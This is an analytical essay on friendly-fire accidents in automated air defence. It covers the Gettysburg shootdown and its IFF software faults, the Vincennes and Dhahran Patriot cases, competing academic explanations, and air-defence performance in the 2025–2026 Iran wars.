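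An automated system attaches an aircraft's identity to its track. If the radar loses the aircraft and finds it again, the computer may start a new track with no history, and the aircraft must be identified again. Eyer reports that at least one operator had earlier received a valid Mode 5 reply from the first jet. The ship then shut down a large part of its radar to avoid harming the helicopter, as cruisers do, and when coverage returned an operator labelled the newly found track "Vampire", the code word for an incoming missile. If this is what happened, the ship had correctly identified the aircraft and then lost that identification during a routine procedure. With reliable IFF, it could have identified the aircraft again within a few seconds.

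Human backup suffered from the same lack of information. The strike group ran on "command by negation", which lets a subordinate act unless a superior objects. This is quick and suits a force whose senior officers can see what their subordinates see. But the staff on the Truman did not know about the cruiser's IFF failures, and the cruiser's crew did not know which aircraft were still out, though in each case those on the other ship did. Eyer reports that one person on the carrier did announce on the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to be noticed amid the noise.

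The E-2D's radar trouble and the helicopter's return seem to have been coincidences with no common cause, and in that respect the night fits Perrow's idea of small failures that combine in ways nobody foresaw. The IFF faults do not fit that idea, because the crew had logged them day after day.

### People decided to fire

The Gettysburg's crew, rather than an automated system, decided to fire. Shukla names three people involved in the decision: the officer running anti-aircraft warfare, the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons, and the captain. The crew announced the engagement by voice and described it as self-defence. They had perhaps a minute or two between detecting the tracks and launching.

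The shootdown is therefore evidence about automated identification and shared data, not automatic firing. It would be a mistake to group it with the Patriot case in which an order to ready the launchers set off a launch. On the Gettysburg, a person had to approve each shot, but this did not protect the jets, because the people approving the shot relied on the same tactical picture as the machine.

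The ship had one automatic safeguard against firing on the jets. According to Eyer, the ship sends an IFF challenge before any missile launch, and the system will not let the crew shoot at a target that gives a valid Mode 5 reply. If a friendly aircraft's reply does not get through, the system permits the shot, so the safeguard gave the least protection when IFF was failing and the crew most needed it. The designers could hardly have made the system block the shot instead, because a ship that could not fire whenever IFF was unhealthy would be defenceless against real missiles, and on the Gettysburg IFF was unhealthy about 11 times a day.

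### Training or software?

The Navy's public explanation, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. Forceful backup means that a subordinate or colleague who sees a mistake speaks up until somebody listens. The explanation does not mention the technology.

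On the day the Navy published that summary, a Navy official told reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". The official added that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting, and that the Navy had found a number of faults in the Aegis code that put crews at some risk.

Good evidence supports the Navy's emphasis on people. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The carrier's approach controllers were already talking to the first jet. The investigators also thought that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot, though 40 seconds is not long to hear of the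 first one, realise the mistake and intervene.

The fleet-wide fault lends this argument some further support. If other ships had the same defect and did not shoot down friendly jets, the defect alone was not enough, and something else about the Gettysburg made the difference. The cruiser's long separation from the carrier is the obvious candidate. But the other ships may just have been luckier, since few can have had a helicopter landing, a faulty early-warning radar, a change of watch and friendly jets on approach within the same few minutes. The Gettysburg was also not the only ship to fire on a friendly aircraft by mistake during the campaign. Business Insider notes that a German warship fired on an American drone in February 2024 and missed because its own radar malfunctioned.

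Fixing the Mode 5 software is the single repair that would most probably have saved the aircraft. If Mode 5 had worked, and Eyer's description of the firing lock is correct, the ship could not have launched at either jet, whatever its crew believed. Better training would have made it more likely that somebody checked the track's speed, telephoned the carrier or shouted on the radio, but someone would still have had to do so within a minute or two, at the end of a long night. The summary's omission of the software failure is serious because, of the two failures, it was the one that mattered to other ships.

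The crew's errors also mattered. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain now at the research organisation RAND, told Task & Purpose that the ship had defective identification equipment and inadequately trained watchstanders. A well-drilled crew could have treated every "unknown" with suspicion once IFF began to fail. The Gettysburg's crew didn't know how unreliable their equipment was, and each problem made the other more dangerous.

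The investigators put most of the blame on the captain, Hodges. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrote that he had "low situational awareness". They also found that earlier decisions beyond his control had contributed, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shot. The case for blaming Hodges is stronger than the case for blaming the Patriot tactical director in 2003. The cruiser's faults had filled its log for at least a week, and a captain who knows that IFF is failing can report it and demand more evidence before shooting. But a captain who has seen only the symptoms may not realise that one software fault could be hiding both signals that mark an aircraft as friendly.

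John Lucas replaced Hodges on 30 January 2025. Hodges had held the command since February 2023, and The Washington Times describes the change as the end of a standard two-year tour, though some reports treat it as a dismissal. The Navy says it has taken "accountability actions" and will not publish them.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the Navy's forces in the region at the time, made a more unusual admission when he signed off on the report. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. Somebody had information about the cruiser's IFF, its data link, its weeks away from the carrier and its crew's proficiency. Each may have looked tolerable separately, but Wikoff's point was that nobody had assessed them together.

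### The Navy's repairs

Officials said in December 2025 that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. The lost jet cost roughly $60 million, according to Business Insider. The official who described the fleet-wide IFF fault said the Navy had worked to fix the software and was "on a path" to clearing the rest of its backlog of known defects, so the work was still unfinished a year after the incident.

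The Navy also began 15 initiatives in its combat training organisation, led by the centre that develops tactics for surface ships. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is responsible for bringing lessons from accidents into training. Hakimzadeh recommended sending the investigation to dozens of units. Shukla reports that, in the short term, the strike group sharply reduced its flying and tightened its air-defence procedures, which protects pilots but also gives an enemy some of what it wants.

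Spending and the number of initiatives don't show whether a cruiser would now recognise its own aircraft under the same conditions. The closest independent evidence dates from March 2025, early in the repair work, when the Navy tested Aegis on the Gettysburg's sister ship USS Chosin. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* reports that exercises in which the Chosin and a destroyer tracked targets over a Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) network "revealed performance issues of both Aegis and CEC". DOT&E also reported continuing concerns about the stability of the software behind the Aegis displays and the SPY-1 radar. Mechanical problems aboard the Chosin cut the test short.

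The Chosin also had trouble with shared tracks, so the problem was not confined to the badly prepared Gettysburg. DOT&E does not say whether the Chosin also had the Gettysburg's IFF fault. The Navy expects to finish testing this family of Aegis software in fiscal 2027, and the report on its effectiveness will be classified. At the briefing in December 2025, a senior official would not promise "with full confidence" that the Navy had dealt with everything that could go wrong.

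## Studies that compare several air-defence accidents

The Navy blamed the Gettysburg shootdown mainly on training, while Navy officials admitted that the software was faulty. Researchers can't tell from one accident which kind of cause matters more, so some compare several. Three such studies rely on the same two cases, the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but each reaches a different conclusion.

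### Three explanations for the same accidents

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces accidents to how armed forces buy software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials and a contractor settle the requirements, and the contractor then designs, builds, tests and delivers the system. Its future users have little say until the tests, when changes are expensive. Ding argues that this causes accidents in three ways: displays confuse users, developers overlook hazards that an operator might have pointed out, and known hazards remain because it is too late to redesign the system.

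Ding chose the Vincennes and Patriot cases because other scholars treat them as standard examples of normal accidents or of poor training, which makes them a hard test for a rival theory. In the third case, the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017 after its crew lost track of which touch-screen station controlled the ship, and ten sailors died. The fourth case is a success from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when an Air Force software team called Kessel Run used reports from users to repair overloaded flight-planning software within 12 hours. Ding used process tracing, following each case back through documents and interviews to look for evidence that only one of the theories would predict.

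CSET studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in three cases. Two concern Tesla drivers and airline pilots, and the third compares Patriot with Aegis. The two weapons do similar jobs and have similar modes, so differences in how crews treat them should come from the organisations that use them. CSET concludes that the Army relied more on automation and the Navy more on people. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and training taught crews to trust the system. In the Navy, several qualified sailors helped identify each track even when Aegis could do it alone. In CSET's view, the Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake to the Patriot crews by disregarding correct information from Aegis.

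Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air-defence systems used by at least 60 states, from rapid-fire guns on ships to ballistic missile defences. Their selection covers the main developers and includes systems that campaigners consider unproblematic as well as some that have shot down airliners. They combined the catalogue with accident studies and concluded that decades of small upgrades have left operators supervising decisions they have neither the time nor the information to examine. They argue that armed forces have come to accept this as normal without ever openly deciding to.

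The catalogue supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that many systems can react very fast (about six seconds for several ship-defence weapons), but not how much time their crews usually have. Much of the information comes from manufacturers' marketing, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that they seldom know the rules under which crews use the automatic modes. To show that human control has shrunk, they would need to compare what crews decided in 1980 with what they decide now, because a gun that reacts in six seconds may have replaced either a crew that weighed each target or no defence at all.

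Two of the accidents they compare also have as much to do with missing information as with automation. In 2014, a Buk missile launcher in eastern Ukraine shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, killing 298 people. The launcher was operating without its usual command vehicle and probably had no access to civilian flight data. In 2020, an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176. An Iranian commander said the air-defence network had repeatedly warned the crew of incoming cruise missiles, but that the operator could not get through to ask permission to fire and had about ten seconds to decide. The commander had an interest in excusing the crew, but if the account is right, the network delivered a false alarm and then failed when the operator needed to check it.

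### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, one of the first Aegis cruisers to see combat, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. An Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors aboard the USS Stark the year before, and under new rules captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. In *The Fog of War*, the Navy's official history of the incident, Cox (2018) writes that the cruiser had entered Iranian waters against standing orders and that the Navy at first kept this from the public.

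Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the next few minutes from witness accounts and the ship's data tapes in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:43 | The Vincennes and another American ship open fire on the gunboats. |
| 06:47 | Flight 655 takes off for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The cruiser's radar detects it 87 kilometres away. |
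| 06:50 | An operator sees a military IFF code and announces a possible F-14. One of the cruiser's two main guns jams, and the ship turns so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fall from the consoles. |
| 06:51 | Officers tell headquarters that they intend to fire at 37 kilometres unless the aircraft turns away. Someone calls out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain, William Rogers, raises a hand to acknowledge it. |
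| 06:52 | The aircraft passes 37 kilometres without answering radio warnings. Rogers holds fire. |
| 06:53–06:54 | Rogers hears that the aircraft is descending towards the ship, and decides to fire. |
| 06:54 | Two missiles hit the airliner 15 kilometres away. It is at about 4,100 metres and still climbing. |

The F-14 label probably came from a small mistake with the IFF equipment. An operator can set it to receive replies from a particular distance, but the setting does not follow a moving aircraft. The operator had set it to the area around Bandar Abbas and seems to have left it there while the airliner flew on. It may then have picked up a signal from a fighter parked at the airfield, because the weather was carrying signals unusually far. The main Aegis system recorded only the airliner's civilian code throughout the flight. But another operator put "F-14" next to the track on the large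 shared screens, which showed position, course and speed but not current altitude.

The frigate USS Sides was about 33 kilometres from the Vincennes and exchanged tracks with it over Link 11, an older data network. Two of the frigate's sailors recognised the aircraft as a regular airline flight and remembered telling an officer, who did not recall being told. The frigate's captain, David Carlson, also decided the aircraft was no threat. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he thought it had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Cox writes that Carlson did not share this assessment because he assumed the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, had a better picture.

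Later accounts present Carlson's judgement as more certain than the inquiry does. Most of the reasons Fogarty records for it would also have applied to an F-14, such as the aircraft's distance from the frigate and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Still, the two ships had much the same data, and the frigate's crew understood it better with simpler equipment. The crew also had an easier task, since they were not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying straight at them.

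### Did the track number mislead the crew?

The crew may have read another aircraft's data because Aegis changed the airliner's track number during the flight from 4474 to 4131, the number the Sides was using. The executive summary of Fogarty's report uses 4131 from the start, so it doesn't show the change. The detailed findings confirm the change and show that at 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got the data of a different aircraft, which was 204 kilometres away at about 3,600 metres and 448 knots.

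Cox goes further, stating that Rogers asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots. The inquiry's published timeline, from which the Navy removed some passages, does not include this exchange. After the shootdown, the Vincennes reported a target flying at 445 knots. That is close to the distant aircraft's speed and about 60 knots faster than the airliner's, which supports the idea that the crew mixed up the two aircraft.

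The crew's distance reports are evidence against the idea that the sailor who kept announcing a descent was reading the data for 4474. The sailor also announced the aircraft's distance, and remembered giving it as about 20 and then 17 kilometres. These figures were right for the airliner, whereas the data for 4474 would have shown about 200 kilometres. Aegis had also dropped 4474 before the last and most urgent of these reports. Several sailors remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet (2,400 metres) around the time of firing, when the tapes show the airliner above 12,000 feet. The airliner had climbed through 7,800 feet two or three minutes earlier, and its wreckage fell through that height after the missiles hit. The sailors may have remembered either of those moments as part of the approach.

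The number certainly changed, and the change may explain the wrong speed. It is a weak explanation for the reports of a descent, and Cox is wrong to present it as settled.

### How well the Vincennes fits each explanation

Ding's best evidence comes from Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Jaffe had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, and in the mid-1970s he pushed for a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare altitude readings from different times, either in their heads or on paper. Jaffe recalled that the Navy's review of the software requirements amounted to "one meeting of a few hours". After the accident, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy look into such a display. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to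 U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon promised to modify the displays and to test operators psychologically, and that it disciplined nobody.

A better display would have removed one reason to fire, but it might not have saved the airliner, because Rogers would still have faced an aircraft that was labelled an F-14, ignored warnings and flew straight at the ship. Crowe thought the reports of a descent were unlikely to have been decisive, because Rogers heard the first only 20 to 30 seconds before deciding. An aircraft at the airliner's true altitude could also still have attacked. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought instead that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

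The inquiry strongly supports CSET's claim that the crew gave too little weight to correct data from Aegis. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the Aegis data had been his only source of information. Rogers's main air-defence adviser had the right altitude on a console directly in front of him but relied on colleagues' reports, explaining, "I had no reason to doubt them". However, CSET is wrong that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to do so. The F-14 label also began with an equipment reading that sailors believed too readily, so "bias against automation" describes only part of what went wrong.

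The case fits Bode and Watts's argument least well. Captain Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds, postponed the shot once and then turned the firing key himself, so automation had not taken the decision away from him. But Bode and Watts also argue that operators need to understand how their equipment works and where it fails. An operator who remembered that the IFF setting did not follow the aircraft might have questioned the military code.

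### The clock error at Dhahran

The Dhahran failure was the opposite kind of error. On 25 February 1991, the Patriot battery there did not fire at the Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 soldiers in their barracks. The General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, published the details of the software fault in 1992.

Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimal, and the computer cut it off to fit a 24-bit register. The stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. The computer counted 36,000 tenths of a second every hour, so the error grew by

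0.000000095 × 36,000 ≈ 0.0034 seconds per hour.

The radar followed a missile by predicting its next position and searching a small window, called a range gate, around that point. A timing error shifted the window by the error multiplied by the missile's speed. The table is based on an assumed speed of two kilometres a second.

| Hours since the last restart | Timing error | Shift of the window |
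|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.027 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.069 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.343 seconds | 687 metres |

The battery had been running for about 100 hours. Its radar detected the Scud, then searched for it almost 700 metres from its actual position. The computer found nothing there, so it treated the first detection as false and dropped it.

In 1992 Robert Skeel, a specialist in numerical computing, explained how a clock that lost one second in a million could make Patriot's tracking fail. Tracking depends on the time between two radar echoes, and over a second or so the clock's error is tiny. To handle fast missiles, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting time, but only in some parts of the software. When the computer subtracted a time with the old error from a time without it, the whole accumulated error remained. Using the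 old method throughout would have been safer than mixing the two. In that respect, the failure resembles Perrow's normal accidents.

### Who could have prevented the Dhahran failure?

People had several chances to prevent the harm the error caused. On 11 February, two weeks before the strike, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the window had shifted by 20% of its width after eight hours of running. At that rate, a missile would fall outside the window after about 20 hours, when the shift reached half the width. The Army had corrected software ready by 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long" running times but did not say how long that meant. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike.

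Ding blames a disconnect between the Army's users and the software's developers, who did not expect anybody to run the computer for so long without a restart. This explains well why the fault existed, but Ding's further claim that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the failure seems wrong. Users found the fault and developers corrected it within days, but the message to the crews did not say how long the computer could run before it needed a restart. An instruction to restart it every eight hours would have kept the error small even with the old software, and each restart took only a minute or two. High-reliability theorists expect a good organisation to pass on such warnings clearly.

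The case also shows a gap in the debate about human control. Bode and Watts want operators to be able to question a machine's choice of target and to stop an attack. At Dhahran, the machine had not chosen a target, so the operators had nothing to question or stop. Requiring a person to approve each shot protects against wrongful launches but does not help a crew whose computer has discarded a real missile.

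An accurate clock might not have saved the soldiers. Bode and Watts cite official claims that Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia, but also a congressional inquiry that put its success rate in the war below 9%. If the lower figure is right, Patriot would have had only a small chance of stopping the Scud that killed them, even with an accurate clock.

### The Army and the Navy after 2024

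CSET's comparison, published in November 2024, attributed overreliance on technology to the Army. A month later, the Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American jets. Investigators of the shootdown faulted the cruiser's crew for relying too much on their technology and for wrongly believing that IFF and Link 16 were working.

CSET's evidence for the Navy's scepticism was already thin. It comes partly from a 1991 training manual, which warned that IFF equipment might not be working and told crews to send aircraft to look at the contact. But if time was short and the right IFF reply did not come, the manual said "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that followed it could know that IFF was unreliable and still shoot down a friendly aircraft whose reply had not got through, which is close to what happened in 2024.

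The two services' policies did differ. The Army relied on automatic mode in 2003, while people aboard the Gettysburg decided on each shot. But the difference in crews' attitudes, which was CSET's main point, no longer has much support. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado and the crew of the Gettysburg both approved a shot because they believed what their screens showed. The Gettysburg's crew had trained too little with their strike group, so the case could show what happens when the Navy falls short of its own standards, which would support CSET's broader claim that training shapes how people use automation. However, no accident could count against CSET's theory if good results are treated as proof of the Navy's approach and bad results as departures from it.

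The Gettysburg case in 2024 gives Ding's theory more support. The ship's IFF fault existed across the fleet, and the crew had logged it daily. Ding expects known hazards to persist in this way. But *Machine Failing* notes that the armed forces are moving Aegis to more continuous software development, the remedy that Ding recommends. If the Gettysburg's faulty software came from the new process, the case would count against the remedy. An account of how the Navy developed that software would test the theory better than the Kabul airlift does, because the worst likely outcome in Kabul was an aircraft landing in the wrong country.

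### What a few disasters can show

All three accidents Ding studied involved software that contractors had developed with little input from users. The strength of this evidence against the process depends on how common such software is. If contractors developed 90% of military systems this way, and the process had no effect on safety, three randomly chosen accidents would all involve it 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Ding's documents can show how a poor display or an unrepaired fault contributed to a particular accident. To show that waterfall development makes accidents more likely, Ding would also need to count the systems built this way that worked safely for years.

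CSET's comparison of two Patriot shootdowns in 2003 with one Aegis shootdown in 1988 also leaves out how many friendly aircraft each system had tracked and how often its crews had come close to firing. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether Army or Navy crews have the higher error rate.

Even a thorough inquiry records some causes better than others. Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the Vincennes report and none to RCA. Military officers usually write such reports, and Ding argues that they tend to avoid criticising senior procurement officials. A researcher who relied on official inquiries would therefore find much more evidence of operator error than of bad design, regardless of which was actually more common.

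The same report shows how useful routine records can be. Fogarty found that American ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the month before the shootdown, and that only two of those challenges went to airliners. Oman's air traffic control centre handled at least 1,775 airline flights in one week that July, or about 7,600 a month at the same rate, which gives roughly one challenge for every 3,800 flights. This figure is rough, because many of those flights went nowhere near a warship and the count comes from just after the shootdown. But it suggests that crews were normally good at telling airliners from threats, and that an explanation of the Vincennes shootdown should include whatever was unusual about that morning.

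The records also describe a near miss on 8 June 1988, almost four weeks before Flight 655 was shot down. The frigate USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai, and the pilot turned as instructed and almost collided with another airliner. The challenges were supposed to protect airliners from warships, but they had created a new danger. Dubai's controllers made a formal protest, and the American embassy apologised.

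The most useful evidence about the Dhahran failure came from Israeli data on a battery that had not failed. The data showed the tracking window drifting after eight hours, before the error was large enough to lose a missile, and gave the Army two weeks' warning. Only measurements from normal operation could reveal the fault in time, because an accident study could begin only after the 28 deaths.

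## Air defence in the 2025 and 2026 wars with Iran

Two recent wars tested connected air defences against thousands of targets. Israel fought Iran for 12 days in June 2025, with American help. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a longer war, in which Iran has fired missiles and drones at Israel, the Gulf states and American bases. In the second war, friendly forces fired on American fighters at least twice. Three F-15Es came down over Kuwait in March, and an F-16 came down near the Strait of Hormuz in December. Both times, the shots apparently came from other aircraft.

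The governments involved have released little data on how their defences performed. Officials have described their performance in general terms, outside analysts have worked from videos and satellite images, and some of the most confident accounts come from people who sell or promote command systems.

### An emptied base in June 2025

In June 2025, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. The War Zone described the defence as the largest Patriot salvo in US military history. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that most people had left the base beforehand and that two Patriot batteries, with about 44 soldiers, remained to defend it. Satellite images showed that aircraft had also left.

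The crews expected an attack and had few friendly aircraft nearby, so identification was much easier than in Iraq in 2003. Their success is evidence that Patriot crews can handle a sudden missile attack, but it is little evidence of whether they would have recognised a friendly jet returning to base.

Iran's air defences fared badly. According to the American think tank FPRI (2025), Israel destroyed early-warning radars in its opening strikes and then controlled the air for the rest of the war. Videos showed Iran firing guns at Israeli aircraft but hardly any surface-to-air missiles. FPRI also cites an analysis suggesting that an attacker could easily overwhelm the air-defence command at Natanz, a nuclear site.

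*The Eroding Shield* (2026), by JINSA, a Washington think tank that favours close military ties with Israel, describes a similar Iranian effort in 2026 to blind the defenders' sensors. The aircraft Iran damaged on the ground included an E-3, a radar plane whose crew build and share a picture of what is in the air. An attack on such a plane can make it harder for units that Iran never hit to identify aircraft.

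### How closely the defences worked together in 2026

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Iran attacked seven countries in the first 36 hours. The National (2026) described a Gulf response with fighters on the outer ring, then long-range interceptors, then short-range defences such as machine guns and jammers. This arrangement saves expensive interceptors, but it sends friendly jets towards the same drones and missiles that other crews are trying to shoot down. JINSA lists small and crowded airspace among the factors that limited engagements.

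US Central Command, which runs the war, told the Pentagon's inspector general that it had relied on "regionally integrated air defense networks", a phrase that does not specify what the networks carried. The statement appears in the inspector general's *Operation Epic Fury Lead Inspector General Report to the United States Congress* (2026). Epic Fury is the American name for the operation.

The defence commentator Laird (2026) gives almost the opposite account in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, writing that the coalition fought "from multiple, unconnected air pictures". In the Defense Daily version of the article, Laird adds that national systems operated in parallel and that none could see the others' pictures well enough to coordinate fire. Neither version includes engagement data. Laird uses the argument to urge the Pentagon to buy IBCS, the Army's command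 system, four times as fast, at about $720 million a year.

*The New Era of Air and Missile Defense* (Isler, 2026) is the most informative account. Isler is a retired Air Force general who led Central Command's work on air defence with its partners, and discloses working for Northrop Grumman, the main contractor for IBCS. In Isler's account, coalition forces benefited from sharing warnings and a common picture, but they still fought largely as separate units, each relying on its own radar to shoot. Isler also reports that they had trouble with incompatible sensors, backup communications, data sharing and unclear lines of command.

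Isler's account helps reconcile the other two. The coalition seems to have had, at least in part, the two looser degrees of connection (cues and a shared picture), but little shared fire control across national borders. That arrangement could reasonably count as integrated for Central Command and inadequate for Laird, though calling it "unconnected" goes too far.

Isler's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the proposed remedy, which is closer to what Northrop Grumman sells. But Isler concedes that politics limits integration long before technology does. Governments want to decide for themselves when to fire, and may not want a neighbour to see their radar data or use it to plan an attack. Buying the same equipment would not resolve these concerns. Isler recommends sharing warnings and tracks first, then practising command arrangements in peacetime, and sharing fire control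 only later.

### Interceptor use and duplicated shots

By 30 March 2026, Gulf countries had reported almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 Shahed drones fired at them, and the attacks had used up at least 2,400 interceptors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026). It notes that the official launch reports are "not comprehensive".

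The rate of attacks varied. Caine said on 10 March that ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90% and drone attacks by 83% since the start of the war (quoted in *MQ-9s Over Iran*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). But Bloomberg Government described the last weekend of March as one of the heaviest for missile attacks on the Gulf. An average for the month therefore understates how busy crews were on the heaviest days.

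Laird claims that the coalition wasted interceptors because two batteries often shot at the same missile without knowing it. This is the problem in the earlier example of ten launchers that cannot communicate, and it may well have happened, but the published totals can't confirm it. They come to two interceptors per ballistic missile, and according to Middle East Eye, defenders generally fire about two at each target even without such duplication, in case one misses.

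The same totals are also consistent with a lot of waste. Suppose crews ignored 300 of the missiles that were going to land in the sea or the desert. Two interceptors for each of the other 900 would make 1,800, leaving 600 to explain. Those 600 could all be duplicates, or crews could have fired them at drones or after a first pair missed. To tell these apart, investigators would need each country's firing logs, with times and track numbers, and no country has published them.

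Isler, who has inside experience and a commercial reason to stress poor coordination, attributes the shortage to the use of advanced interceptors against large numbers of cheaper weapons rather than to duplicated shots. This explanation is the better supported of the two and does not require a hidden coordination failure.

The number of interceptors fired is uncertain. Ukraine's defence ministry said that Gulf states had fired 800 Patriot interceptors in the first three days, more than the 600 Ukraine had used in four years. *$6m fireworks* (2026) reports that the ministry later admitted its figures covered only certain advanced types. The article adds that governments guard such numbers because they show how much effort it takes to defend against an attack. This secrecy makes it hard to assess official denials of shortages, such as those in The New Arab's *Qatar and UAE deny they are short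 of interceptors* (2026).

The American shortage is better established. Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026) reports that the inspector general confirmed it in September, contradicting President Trump. The inspector general put the cost of munitions used by the end of June at $22.3 billion, but that figure covers the whole operation and cannot be used to judge how efficiently air-defence crews fired.

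### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated the same day that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake while Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking.

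"Air defenses" can mean fighters or ground-based missiles, and Central Command did not specify which. Several commentators assumed a missile battery was responsible. New Lines Magazine wrote that the "general consensus" pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot, then discussed Patriot's software. Laird's Defense Daily article blames ground operators who followed their procedures correctly. The other version wrongly states that the aircraft "were not hit".

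The better evidence suggests that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the three US F-15s. Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) reports that three people familiar with early reports gave The Wall Street Journal this account. One of them, a US official, said that a single F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that the magazine's own sources said on 3 March that ground fire was no longer the leading theory.

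The physical evidence also fits the report. Images appear to show one F-15E spiralling down with its tail on fire and both vertical fins missing. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews' survival suggested a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead, fired from behind. The War Zone also thought the damage matched an air-to-air missile, though it could not confirm the report.

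No public finding had settled the matter by early December. In June, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) described the claim that one F/A-18 had shot down all three jets as uncorroborated. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that the misidentification remained unexplained. *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), updated on 5 October, only repeats Central Command's report of friendly fire.

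### Why a pilot might have fired

Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a command post in a Kuwaiti port the day before.

In June, Iranian state television offered another explanation. It interviewed three men, their faces hidden, who said they had flown two F-5 fighters to Kuwait at a height of less than 15 metres and bombed an American base. They claimed that the raid confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es. Iran has an obvious interest in this story, and the men said the raid took place on the second day of the war, while the F-15Es were shot down early on the third. But Central Command also mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft. If Iranian jets had recently crossed the border, a Kuwaiti pilot who saw three fighters on radar had some reason to suspect they were hostile.

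According to the former fighter pilot, a pilot who sees an unknown aircraft should first send an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes back, fly close enough to identify it by eye. Even then, the lack of a reply does not justify a shot without some sign of hostile intent. It is not publicly known whether the F-15Es had their transponders on, whether the Kuwaiti jet could read their replies, or whether a controller on the ground had already labelled them hostile. Each possibility would need a different fix. For example, new transponder rules would not help if the mistake began with the controller's label.

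If one pilot did fire all three missiles, the case also weakens Scharre's argument for having a person approve each shot. The pilot would have made three decisions, but probably all based on the same mistaken belief. The second and third decisions would have added little protection if nothing happened between the shots to change the pilot's mind.

Laird thinks IBCS would probably have prevented the incident. That would be plausible if a battery had fired, because the network could have shown the battery's crew that the F-15Es were friendly. However, IBCS connects ground radars and launchers, and an F/A-18 pilot fires the jet's own missiles. A better shared picture could still have helped if it had reached the pilot or the pilot's controller in time, but the purchase Laird recommends would not have guaranteed that.

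### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman after several Iranian drone and missile attacks on merchant ships and American forces. The pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, Central Command said in a preliminary assessment that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly.

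*U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) adds that an unnamed US official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet, as Iranian officials had said earlier. A full investigation is under way, and Central Command has not named the type of aircraft that fired.

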